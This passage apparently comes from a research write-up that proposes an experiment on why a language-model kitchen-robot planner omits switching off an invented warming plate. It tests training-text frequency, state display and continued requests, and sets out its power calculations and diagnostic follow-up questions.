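Researchers can't easily change what an existing model has read about hobs, but they can invent an appliance it has never read about, such as a warming plate that stays hot until someone switches it off. They could train copies of one model on a few hundred short recipes that use the plate and a manual that explains how it works. For half of the copies, 5% of the recipes would mention switching the plate off, and for the other half, 95% would. All of the copies could work out from the manual that the plate needs switching off.

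Each copy then plans meals that use the plate. The list of robot actions always includes switching it off, and nothing in the prompt mentions safety. The researchers also vary whether the prompt shows the current state of the kitchen after every action, including "warming plate: on", and whether the request continues after the meal, for example with laying out a jigsaw. Each of these happens in half of the trials.

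| Explanation | What should make the planner switch off the plate more often |
|---|---|
| Omission in the training text | Recipes that usually mention the step |
| Stopping at the goal | A request that continues after the meal |
| Poor state tracking | A display that shows the plate is on |

Including or leaving out each of the three changes gives eight versions of the test. With 20 different meals in each version, there are 160 plans, and each change is present in 80 of them. If a change cut omissions from 40% to 20%, a test of that size would detect the difference about four times in five. The ablation suggests the display might work only in combination with something else, and detecting a combined effect of similar size would require roughly four times as many plans.

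Including a cupboard door in the test would help to distinguish stopping at the goal from a broader preference for actions that advance it. If the recipe needs a bowl from the cupboard near the beginning, the robot has the rest of the task to close the door. A planner that merely stops too early should close the door but leave the hotplate on. A planner that skips whatever doesn't advance the meal should leave the door open and the hotplate on, and adding a jigsaw to the end of the request should make little difference.

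After each plan, the researchers could also ask the model whether the plate is on and whether it should be. A wrong answer to the first question would indicate that the model failed to track the plate's state. If the model answers that the plate is on and that this is fine, it probably did not infer from the manual that the plate must be turned off. If it answers that the plate is on but should be off, it could have written the missing line, but the request for a meal did not prompt it to.
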